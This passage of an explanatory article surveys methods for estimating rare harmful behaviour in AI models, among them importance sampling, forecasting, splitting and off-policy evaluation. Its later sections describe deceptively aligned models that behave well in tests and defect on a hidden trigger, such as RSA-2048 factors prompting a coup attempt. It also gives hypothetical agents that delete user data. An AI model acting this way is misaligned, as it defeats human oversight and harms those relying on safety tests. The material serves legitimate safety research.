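| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Besides the number of answers, the two columns differ in how the answers were chosen. The first uses each model's most probable answer, while the second uses random sampling at temperature 1, so even one sampled answer per request might have given a higher figure than the first column. False alarms by the automatic judge may also make the second column too high. The second column also doesn't measure how often a model fails, because a request that got one harmful answer counts the same as a request that got 5,000.

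The number of answers sampled per request also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on many. Suppose model A fails 10% of the time on only 5 requests, and model B fails 1 time in 1,000 on 100 requests. With one answer per request, A should show about 0.5 failures and B about 0.1. With 10,000 answers per request, A fails on 5 requests and B on all 100. B is the better choice if a developer is mainly worried about ordinary users, and A is better if the worry is an attacker who retries every request many times.

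Sampling the same 313 requests more often would not show how a model handles other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 innocent paraphrases of each request, though it refused four of the requests. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. They chose that paraphrase because its estimate was the highest of the 25, and choosing this way tends to overstate the risk when estimates are noisy. But plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. When they took 100 answers to each of 100 requests, 11% of the original requests got a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61% of the worst paraphrases.

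Testers with a fixed budget must choose between more prompts and more answers per prompt. If they only want the average failure rate, they should take one answer to each of as many prompts as possible, because repeating a prompt samples only the model's randomness, while using a new one also samples the differences between prompts. Repeats are useful for estimating how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, which helps in forecasting.

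### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict failures in a much larger deployment. Their starting point is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal when a tester tries them once, but if one would get a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000 and the other 1 time in a billion, the first is much closer to failing. The method has five steps:

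1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate S, the share of all queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 test queries, S runs from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points.
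5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. This gives the score ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Going from the worst of 100 queries to the worst of 1,000 halves the exponent, from −6 to −3. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3%, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%, even though no query in the test exceeded 0.1%.

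The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three shapes, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. Jones and colleagues have no proof that elicitation scores follow this shape. They argue for it by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, then check whether the forecasts are accurate.

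The main experiments used up to 100,000 model-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Forecasts extrapolated from 100 to 1,000 of these queries to as many as 90,000 others, and further for some measures. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

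| Forecast for the dangerous topics | Line through the top ten | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row uses 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

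The line did better on every measure and underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. But some of its errors were huge. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten. The paper also reports that only 72% of its worst-query forecasts came that close. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

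Most of these forecasts were also for the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. The researchers ran a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting an answer as harmful if it contained a key word. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that no query would be worse than the worst one in the test. In cases where the highest probability was below 50% in the test and above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the rise above 50% three times out of four.

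The researchers also tested the method on misaligned choices, such as seeking power, by asking a model multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no tested system prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases, the method's advantage was smaller, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

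The method is meant to extrapolate from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment, a span of six orders of magnitude, but the experiments covered at most three.

### New kinds of query

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Their experiments drew both sets from the same pool, so they couldn't test this assumption. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for models.

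The forecast can fail even if the assumption holds. Suppose, in the example above, that 1 query in 50,000 uses a trick that gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten highest scores and the forecast of 18% stay the same. But a deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of including the trick. Fitting a better curve wouldn't help, because the scores of common queries may carry no information about the trick.

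Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, looked for this problem in real prompts. They took about 86,000 prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246. These factors come from the deployment size with the worst forecast for each model, and from test sets of only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used.

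With larger test sets, the error could reverse. Schwarzer and Niekum tried a similar offensive-word score on a broader set of WildChat prompts and always forecast to ten times as many prompts as they had tested. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. They suspect it was too high because scores level off near a maximum while the forecast line keeps rising. A developer can't correct the method with a fixed safety margin, because the size and direction of the error depend on the model, the score and the size of the test.

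Forecasts of rare harmful outcomes are even less accurate when deployment prompts come from a different mix than test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum measured this with a game in which the goal is to get a model to reveal a secret password. When test and deployment prompts came from the same mix, the forecast of the worst leak was typically off by a factor of about 60. When the test used only the mildest kind of prompt and deployment used the other kinds, the typical error grew to a factor of about 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

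Checking that test queries resemble real ones overall offers little protection. If one message in a million uses a new trick, the two sets of queries are nearly identical by any ordinary measure, but the worst query's chance of getting a harmful answer may rise from almost zero to almost 100%. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the gap between the two sets' highest scores can be arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment, however close the two distributions are by two standard measures.

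A developer can allow for the change if they can put an upper bound on how much more common risky queries will be in deployment than in the test. If queries scoring above any high threshold will be at most ten times as common, the developer can make the forecast for ten times as many queries. In the example, that raises the predicted worst case for 100,000 queries from 18% to 42%. But nobody can set such a bound for a kind of query that the test distribution doesn't contain at all.

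In their forecasting experiment, Angell and colleagues split 7,725 paraphrases at random, used 30% to estimate the risk, and predicted the worst case among the rest fairly accurately. But each request had 25 paraphrases, so almost every request in the second group also had a version in the first. The experiment shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar requests, which is useful given how much wording matters, but it doesn't test new requests.

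Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to run their forecast on live traffic after release. The forecast would then include new kinds of query as people began to send them, and the developer could refit the line before those queries became common. The forecast still couldn't account for a new trick that nobody had tried yet.

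## Sampling rare outcomes more often and correcting the estimate

The coding agent deletes user data in 1 run out of 10,000, and only after it has broken a build, which it does in 1 run out of 200. Testers can therefore skip the other 199 runs by starting every test from a saved copy of a project in which the agent has just broken the build. They then multiply the resulting deletion rate by 1/200 to estimate the rate across all runs.

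In 1,000 tests of this kind, they should expect about 20 deletions, compared with 0.1 in 1,000 ordinary runs. With 20 deletions, the estimate is 20/1,000 × 1/200, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate. Its typical error is about 22%. Ordinary sampling would need about 204,000 runs to be as precise.

The testers also need to know the rate of broken builds, which is 1/200 here. If they estimate it from 10,000 ordinary runs, which should contain about 50 broken builds, the typical error of the final answer rises to 26%. That is still far below the 95% they would get from 11,000 ordinary runs. The saved builds must be ones the agent broke during its own work, because it might react differently to a build that a tester broke by hand. Reusing the same 50 builds 20 times each would also give less information than using 1,000 different builds, since some builds may be much more likely than others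 to lead to a deletion.

This shortcut relies on the agent never deleting data while the build is intact. Suppose it does so in 1 out of 20,000 of those runs. The true rate is then about 1.5 in 10,000, and the test misses a third of it, however often the testers repeat it. Stratified sampling solves this problem. The testers divide runs into groups, called strata, sample each group separately, and weight its failure rate by the group's share of all runs:

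rate = 1/200 × (rate after a broken build) + 199/200 × (rate otherwise)

The estimate is now right on average, but the test is only 2.5 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, down from 204 times, even when the runs are divided in the most precise way, with 91% in the intact group. The large gain in efficiency depended on knowing where failures could not happen. Similarly, oversampling risky conversations improves efficiency little if many of the failures occur in conversations that look harmless.

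### The general formula

Importance sampling extends this idea to any change in how often different runs come up. Let π(x) be the probability of a run x in normal use, and let f(x) be 1 if the run is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate p is the sum of π(x) × f(x) over all runs. Now take a second distribution, q, which produces failures more often. This is the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

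p = Σₓ π(x) × f(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [π(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q. Testers can therefore draw n runs from q and calculate

p̂ = (1/n) × Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ), where w(x) = π(x) / q(x)

A failure that is 50 times as common under q as normal counts as 1/50 of a failure. In the coding example, q produces only runs with broken builds, each 200 times as often as normal, so each deletion counts as 1/200 of a failure.

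The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals p. This requires q to give a non-zero probability to every failure that π can produce, a requirement called the support condition. Angell and colleagues state this condition for every output the tested model can produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) states it only for failures, which is enough because all other outputs add zero to the sum.

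An unbiased estimate can still vary a lot from one test to the next. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) × [Σₓ π(x)² × f(x) / q(x) − p²]

The term π(x)²/q(x) becomes huge when q makes a fairly common failure very rare. The variance is zero if q(x) = π(x) × f(x) / p, a proposal that produces nothing but failures, in the same proportions as normal use. Every weight is then exactly p, and a single run gives the right answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but it shows what to aim for. Yang and colleagues rewrite the variance to separate its two sources:

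Var(p̂) = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the normal mix, and is zero if they match. If half of a proposal's runs fail and the mixes match exactly, 100 runs give a typical error of 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 that precisely.

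### A precise estimate that is ten times too low

Testers can easily see whether a proposal produces many failures. Whether it produces the right mix is much harder to see.

Suppose the coding agent can lose user data in two ways. It deletes the data in 1 of every 10,000 runs and overwrites it with an old backup in 9 of every 10,000, so the total rate is 1 in 1,000. Under the testers' proposal, the agent deletes data in half of its runs but overwrites it in only one run in a million. The support condition holds, since both failures are possible under the proposal.

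A test of 1,000 runs from this proposal contains about 500 deletions, each with a weight of 1/5,000. About 99.9% of such tests contain no overwriting, and the testers report a rate of about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. In about one test in a thousand, an overwriting occurs. That run has a weight of 900, so the testers report that the agent loses data in about 90% of runs. The estimate is correct when averaged over all these tests, even though nearly every individual test is badly wrong.

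The usual checks don't reveal the problem. All the observed failures have the same weight, so the standard formula gives a margin of error of only about 6%. Many researchers also calculate an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few large weights dominate. It has its highest possible value among the failures in this test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own method, the weights of observed failures can't show whether the proposal covers unobserved failures.

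Taking some runs from the unaltered agent helps a little. If 10% of the runs come from it, no weight can exceed 10, which rules out the absurd 90% estimates. But a test of 1,000 runs still has only about a 9% chance of including an overwriting, because only 100 of the runs have a realistic chance of producing one.

Researchers can also miss this problem if they compare methods by squared relative error, which divides the error by the true rate and squares the result. An estimate of zero scores 1, while an estimate ten times too high scores 81, so a method that nearly always underestimates can look good. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement by this score. They therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and report the error that 95% of estimates stay within.

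For safety, an underestimate may be worse than an equally large overestimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that lets testers choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates, and that stays finite when the estimate is zero. In the paper's experiments, increasing this penalty could reverse the ranking of two methods that work from a network's internal activations.

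### A less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a language model's answers to a fixed request. They sample from a copy of the tested model whose internal activations are changed so that it gives harmful answers more often. For each token in an answer, they divide its probability under the tested model by its probability under the changed copy, and the product of these ratios is the answer's weight.

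Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the tested model's own harmful answers less, so the weights vary more. The researchers pull the proposal back towards the tested model in two ways. The first is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token:

q_mix(token) = (1 − α) × q_steered(token) + α × π(token)

The other is to generate only the first t tokens with the proposal and have the tested model finish the answer. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 for every later token, so only the first t tokens affect the weight.

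Mixing ensures that the proposal can produce any answer the tested model can. But it gives weaker protection than taking 10% of whole answers from the tested model, because it works one token at a time. With α = 1/2, each token's ratio is at most 2, but the product over 20 tokens could still reach about a million. Switching back early limits how many ratios are multiplied together.

This leaves three settings to choose: the steering strength, α and t. The researchers sample answers under many random combinations of these settings, weight the harmful answers, and use them to estimate which combination comes closest to the ideal proposal. They tune on 10% of the requests and use one combination for all requests to a given model, so the proposal may fit some requests much better than others.

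On the harmful requests described earlier, estimates from 1,000 proposal answers mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating how often harmless questions led to flattery or made-up facts, and there it helped most when the bad answers were rarest.

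These comparisons leave out every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, because there was no reference figure to compare the estimate with. Testers need the method most for those requests. Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 has a 5 in a trillion chance of answering one particular request harmfully, which ordinary sampling could not realistically confirm. The reference figures are also fairly rough. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

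The method doesn't remove the judge's false alarms. It also needs access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors of closed models can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering, though they describe how to extend it to reasoning and longer conversations.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues would have needed about 100 billion runs to check an estimate of one in a billion by ordinary sampling with a typical error of 10%. They avoided this by choosing events whose probability they could calculate another way, such as GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) using a particular word somewhere in its next 50 tokens.

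At every step of an ordinary run, the model assigns some probability to a given word coming next, even if it then writes something else. Researchers can add up these probabilities, stopping if the word appears. Averaged over all possible runs, the total is exactly the probability that the word appears in a run, so they can estimate that probability without ever seeing the word. For example, if the word has a 1 in 50 billion chance at each of 50 steps, the total is one in a billion.

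The method draws samples from a retrained copy of the tested model, called the proposal. Training rewards the copy for progress towards the event and penalises it for drifting from the original model's probabilities. Across 60 events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 15, at the 95% level. For the less rare of these events, the method took at least 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling on average, including the computation used to train the proposal.

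The method saved much less compute on more complicated events. One set had five events, each requiring GPT-2 to use three particular words in any order. Including training, the method took more compute than ordinary sampling for four of them, and 11 times less for the rarest, which had a probability of about 4 in a million. Data loss caused by an agent is probably more like these combinations than like a single word, since it can happen in many ways and over many steps.

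Training the proposal also requires a signal that shows whether the model is getting closer to the failure. That was easy here because the researchers could use the word's probability. For an agent that deletes data, they suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. If the signal doesn't cover one route to the failure, the penalty for drifting can't restore that route, and the test may give a falsely precise estimate, as in the overwriting example.

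### Splitting and Weighted Ensemble

Splitting makes failures more common without changing the model. Testers pause runs partway through, copy the ones that seem to be heading for a failure, and divide their weight among the copies. Parulekar and Liu describe the principle behind it, which is to write one tiny probability as a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stages 1 and 2)

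Engineers have long used splitting to simulate rare breakdowns. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) points out that the method's effectiveness depends heavily on where the simulated runs split.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a version that physicists developed in the 1990s to simulate how proteins bind. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, each with a weight, and repeats four steps:

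1. Extend: the original model writes the next few tokens of every partial answer.
2. Group: the program puts together partial answers that seem about equally likely to end in harm.
3. Copy or drop: each group gets about the same number of places. The program fills them by drawing at random from the group's members in proportion to their weights, so it copies some members and drops others.
4. Reweight: the program divides the group's total weight equally among its new members.

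The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end. It is unbiased because copying doesn't change a partial answer's expected total weight. A partial answer with weight w, in a group with total weight W and m places, gets m × w/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/m, so their expected total weight is still w. This holds for any grouping, so bad groups make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

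Suppose an agent wipes a live database only if it misreads an instruction, gets access to the database, and then runs the wrong command. Each stage has a 1 in 100 chance once the earlier ones have happened, so the whole sequence has a 1 in a million chance. The program keeps 1,000 partial runs in two groups, with 500 places for runs on track for the failure and 500 for the rest.

| Stage | On-track runs entering it | Weight of each | Expected number that pass | Their total weight |
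|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the instruction | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 10 | 1/100 |
| Obtains access | 500 | 1/50,000 | 5 | 1/10,000 |
| Runs the wrong command | 500 | 1/5,000,000 | 5 | 1/1,000,000 |

The testers get the correct failure rate and five examples of the failure, using about as much compute as 1,000 complete runs. An ordinary test of 1,000 runs would have a 0.1% chance of producing even one example.

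The estimate varies from test to test, with a typical error of about 76%. In about 1.3% of tests, no runs stay on track and the estimate is zero. The five failures may also come from the same misread instruction, which would make them less informative than five separate cases. Still, ordinary sampling would need about 1.7 million runs to match this precision.

Liu, Didier and colleagues measured far smaller gains. In their main test, they estimated how often a tiny model that writes children's stories continued one particular opening with something toxic, which was about once in 80,000 attempts. The best way of grouping partial stories used the model's internal activations at first and a toxicity score later, and it made Weighted Ensemble 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made it only 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and grouping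 at random made it 0.18 times as efficient.

The three-stage example is easy because a run visibly passes each stage. But the first half of a story may give no sign that the second half will be toxic, and then the program has no basis for choosing which partial stories to copy.

The proposal methods did no better in this test. Applying the same efficiency formula to the published results gives about 0.6 for Angell and colleagues' method and 0.5 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to guide the model step by step. These results don't refute the 10 to 20 times saving that Angell and colleagues measured, because they used larger models, different requests and mostly more common failures. The paper also compares average errors, some as low as 1%, but these comparisons mean little because the reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million attempts and so has a typical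 error of 28%.

In three categories of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But this is a weak test of rare failures, because there were only five repetitions and the model gave harmful answers 0.25% to 3.8% of the time.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Using a different story opening, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold for harm, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 per 100,000. They then recalculated every estimate from the existing samples. The estimates from both proposal methods had been within 8% of the true rate under the original definition, but were 58% and 61% too low under the new one. The errors of the Weighted Ensemble versions ranged from 1% to 14%.

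The proposals had learned to write very toxic stories and seldom wrote the milder ones that the new definition added, much as the proposal in the data-loss example seldom overwrote anything. Testers can build a new proposal if they know that the definition has changed, but they have no reason to build one if they forgot a kind of harm at the start. Ordinary sampling is as robust as Weighted Ensemble here, because both draw every token from the original model.

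### Learning from weaker agents

Testers can also look for the starting conditions that make failure likely, but they need failures to learn from, and a reliable agent provides very few. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead studied earlier versions of the same agent, saved during training, which failed much more often.

The researchers tested two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent in simulation. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The other controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing. After about 300,000 training attempts, a typical finished humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 attempts. The researchers trained a network on failures by earlier versions of the agents to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x, such as the track's shape.

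To find a failure, they drew many random starts and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling and chose each start in proportion to P(x) × √f(x), where P(x) is the start's normal probability and f(x) is its predicted probability of failure. The formula uses a square root because the same start can lead to a success or a failure. If two starts are normally equally likely, but one leads to failure 1% of the time and the other 0.01%, the riskier one should be chosen 10 times as often, even though it is 100 times as likely to fail.

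| Median number of runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, predicted starts | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, predicted starts | 750 | 15,000 |

(The last two rows are for a single agent in each task, and "estimate" means getting within a factor of three 95% of the time.)

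The predictor made finding a failure about 200 times faster for the car and over 3,000 times faster for the humanoid, but it made estimating the failure rate only 14 and 34 times faster, respectively. This gap is consistent with the variance formula, because finding a failure takes only one dangerous track, while estimating the rate requires covering all kinds of dangerous track in roughly the right proportions.

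The method also helped choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them, even after 500,000 runs in total, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as one picked from the 36 at random.

The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its weaker versions' failures, and Uesato and colleagues say it isn't enough if the failures look nothing alike. Some of the failures that worry people most in language models seem likely to differ in this way. For instance, an early version that can't recognise a test can't show what a later version will do when it thinks nobody is testing it. The researchers suggest running ordinary tests alongside the predictor and using the ordinary result if it includes several failures.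 This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it won't catch a new kind of failure that is too rare for ordinary testing to find.

Angell and colleagues' method relies on a similar assumption. They also use a less safe version of the tested model, but they create it by steering instead of taking it from the training history.

Self-driving cars show why researchers wanted such methods. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that thinks the harm of one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should then release its car only if it causes fewer than one crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without causing a crash for the company to be 95% confident of that. Testing in a simulator, starting from the most dangerous situations, could greatly reduce the number of miles needed.

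The driving experiment is much easier than the real problem. The simulator generated the tracks, so the researchers could draw as many as they liked from the true distribution and correct for choosing the dangerous ones. A car company has to estimate how often real drivers meet black ice or a child running into the road. If it thinks a situation is ten times rarer than it is, the crashes in that situation will count for a tenth as much as they should. The experiment also varied only the track. Real roads have other drivers who react to the car, so a dangerous situation can develop from an ordinary start.

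Parulekar and Liu write that Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image-recognition networks in 2019, before researchers began using it for language models.

### Judging a new agent from an old agent's logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new agent would perform using only records of a different agent's work. This is appealing for safety tests, since the new agent never gets to damage anything. It is importance sampling with the old agent as the proposal:

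estimated failure rate = average over logged runs of [∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)] × f(run)

Here hₜ is everything the agent had seen and done before its action aₜ. The environment's probabilities cancel, but testers still need the old agent's action probabilities. Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that these are often unavailable because logs may mix data from several models, prompts and settings.

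Long tasks cause a worse problem, because the ratios multiply at every step. Suppose each step offers two actions. The old agent picks each half the time, and the new one picks them 60% and 40% of the time. The ratio at each step is then 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared ratio is 1.04. Over T steps, the average square of the multiplied ratios grows to 1.04 to the power T. Dividing the number of logs by this figure gives a rough effective sample size.

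| Steps per run | Effective sample size of 10,000 logged runs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6,756 |
| 100 | 198 |
| 200 | 4 |

At 200 steps, a typical run has a weight of about 0.02, and a few runs with very large weights determine the estimate. Real agents choose among thousands of possible tokens at each step and write thousands of tokens per task, so their weights can become unstable after far fewer steps. Such logs could not reliably estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

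OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids these ratios because the new model writes the reply being judged. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by switching back to the tested model after the first few tokens, and Weighted Ensemble avoids it by sampling only from the tested model.

Some evaluators cap large weights to stabilise the estimate, but this makes the estimated failure rate too low on average. In the data-loss example, capping weights at 10 would reduce the contribution of an overwrite from 900 to 10. Others train a model to predict the outcome of an action directly, which avoids weights but can be badly biased if the new agent behaves very differently from the old one. Doubly robust methods use weights to correct the errors in such predictions. Liu, Xiong and colleagues consider these methods only a partial solution for long tasks, so they use a simulator of the environment instead.

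None of these methods can supply information that the logs don't contain. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves this with an example in which an old agent never takes an action that the new agent would take. The action leads to a good outcome in one environment and a bad one in another, but the old agent's logs are identical in both. Suppose the old version of the coding agent always asked before deleting a folder and the new version doesn't. The logs can't show what happens when the agent deletes a folder without asking, so any prediction from a simulator trained on them would be a guess.

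## Estimating failure on inputs that testers cannot find

Importance sampling and splitting make rare failures more common in a test, but the failures still have to happen during it. Suppose the coding agent wipes every database it can reach whenever a project contains a particular 20-character key of letters and digits. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible keys, so the agent will not meet the right one in ordinary work. Anyone who has the key can trigger the failure every time, but testers who tried a trillion random keys would have less than a 1 in 10²³ chance of finding it.

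If the agent were an ordinary program, an engineer could read its code and find the line that checks for the key. Even if the program stored only a scrambled form of the key, the engineer would know that a trigger existed and could calculate how likely a random key was to match. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, proposes a similar approach for neural networks in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). It would estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one.

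### Treating a red team as a distribution

ARC's argument starts from adversarial training. A red team, meaning people or programs that try to make a model misbehave, looks for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer do. This can miss some dangerous inputs because users may try things the red team never considered, attackers may search harder, and a model may behave well whenever its inputs look like training. Once catastrophic inputs are rare enough, the red team can't find any.

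A red team that finds nothing still follows some procedure, such as having a language model make random changes to real prompts. That procedure defines a distribution, D, over all the inputs it could have produced. Testers can then ask how likely it was to produce a catastrophic one:

p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

M(x) is the model's action on input x, and C is a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The probability that C(M(x)) = 1 on a randomly drawn input is p. A model with a p of 1 in a billion and a model with a p of 1 in 10²⁰ would both almost certainly pass a million random tests.

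The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how a detector's structure could help testers estimate p, the probability that it outputs 1. Suppose the detector outputs 1 exactly when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, p is 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see all three together, but only about 3 million to measure them separately. This method requires knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, p would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

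### The catastrophe detector

ARC defines a catastrophe as behaviour that must not occur even once in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not count. A detector needs a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and developers must be able to train a useful model that almost never sets it off. ARC also assumes that running the detector on every output after release would take too many resources. Otherwise, a developer could use it as a filter.

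Nobody knows how to build such a detector. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker model that the developers trust. The developers would give it more time than the stronger model had, let it question the stronger model and run experiments, and tell it to flag anything it doesn't understand.

A weaker model may not recognise a smarter model's catastrophic plan. ARC argues that even a poor detector would help if it had some chance of noticing. A detector that caught 1 in 1,000 catastrophic actions would make the estimate 1,000 times too low, but that could still be far above the figure for a safe model. This argument fails if the stronger model knows which catastrophic actions the detector can never recognise, because it could take only those and the estimate would be zero.

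False alarms could also ruin the comparison. Some harmless actions might fool the detector, just as slightly altered pictures can fool an image classifier. If a safe model causes false alarms more often than a dangerous model sets off the detector by acting on its real goals, the estimates won't distinguish the two models. ARC has not made better detectors a priority, because it thinks the estimation itself is more likely to fail.

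### Mistakes by a deceptive model

ARC worries most about a deceptively aligned model, which pretends to be harmless during training so that it can cause harm later. Such a model has to judge whether it is being tested, and evaluation awareness is already common in some tests. However good its judgement is, it will probably mistake a test for real use occasionally.

Suppose it makes this mistake on one in a trillion of the red team's inputs and then tries to build a doomsday device. A benign model could in principle suggest the same plan by accident, but the plan needs so many correct steps that the chance might be 1 in 10⁴⁰. Ordinary testing would show no failures for either model. An estimate wrong by a factor of a million in either direction would still distinguish them, so ARC thinks fairly crude estimates would be enough.

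### An input that only the model expects

A deceptive model could avoid these mistakes by choosing one signal in advance and behaving well until it appears. David Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* retells an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director. A model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and then attempts a coup. It can check the factors by multiplying them. Testers can't include the factors in a test until somebody finds them, and a random guess at two primes of the right size has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

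Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would be about that small for any input distribution the testers could write. Training the model to lower it would probably achieve nothing, because the signal would be much weaker than the random noise in training.

ARC responds that the estimate should include whatever the model knows about its future inputs. If the model expects somebody to publish the factors one day, testers should use that expectation instead of the chance of guessing them at random. Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, spent a year there trying to understand what "knows" means here and still can't explain it. If it means a belief that the model uses in planning, testers have to extract a belief that the model tries to hide, which is an older unsolved problem that ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge. Matolcsi's objection seems right, because the belief would be in the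 model's reasoning when it made its plan, and studying the model's responses to a distribution of other inputs may reveal nothing about that belief.

### Estimating layer by layer

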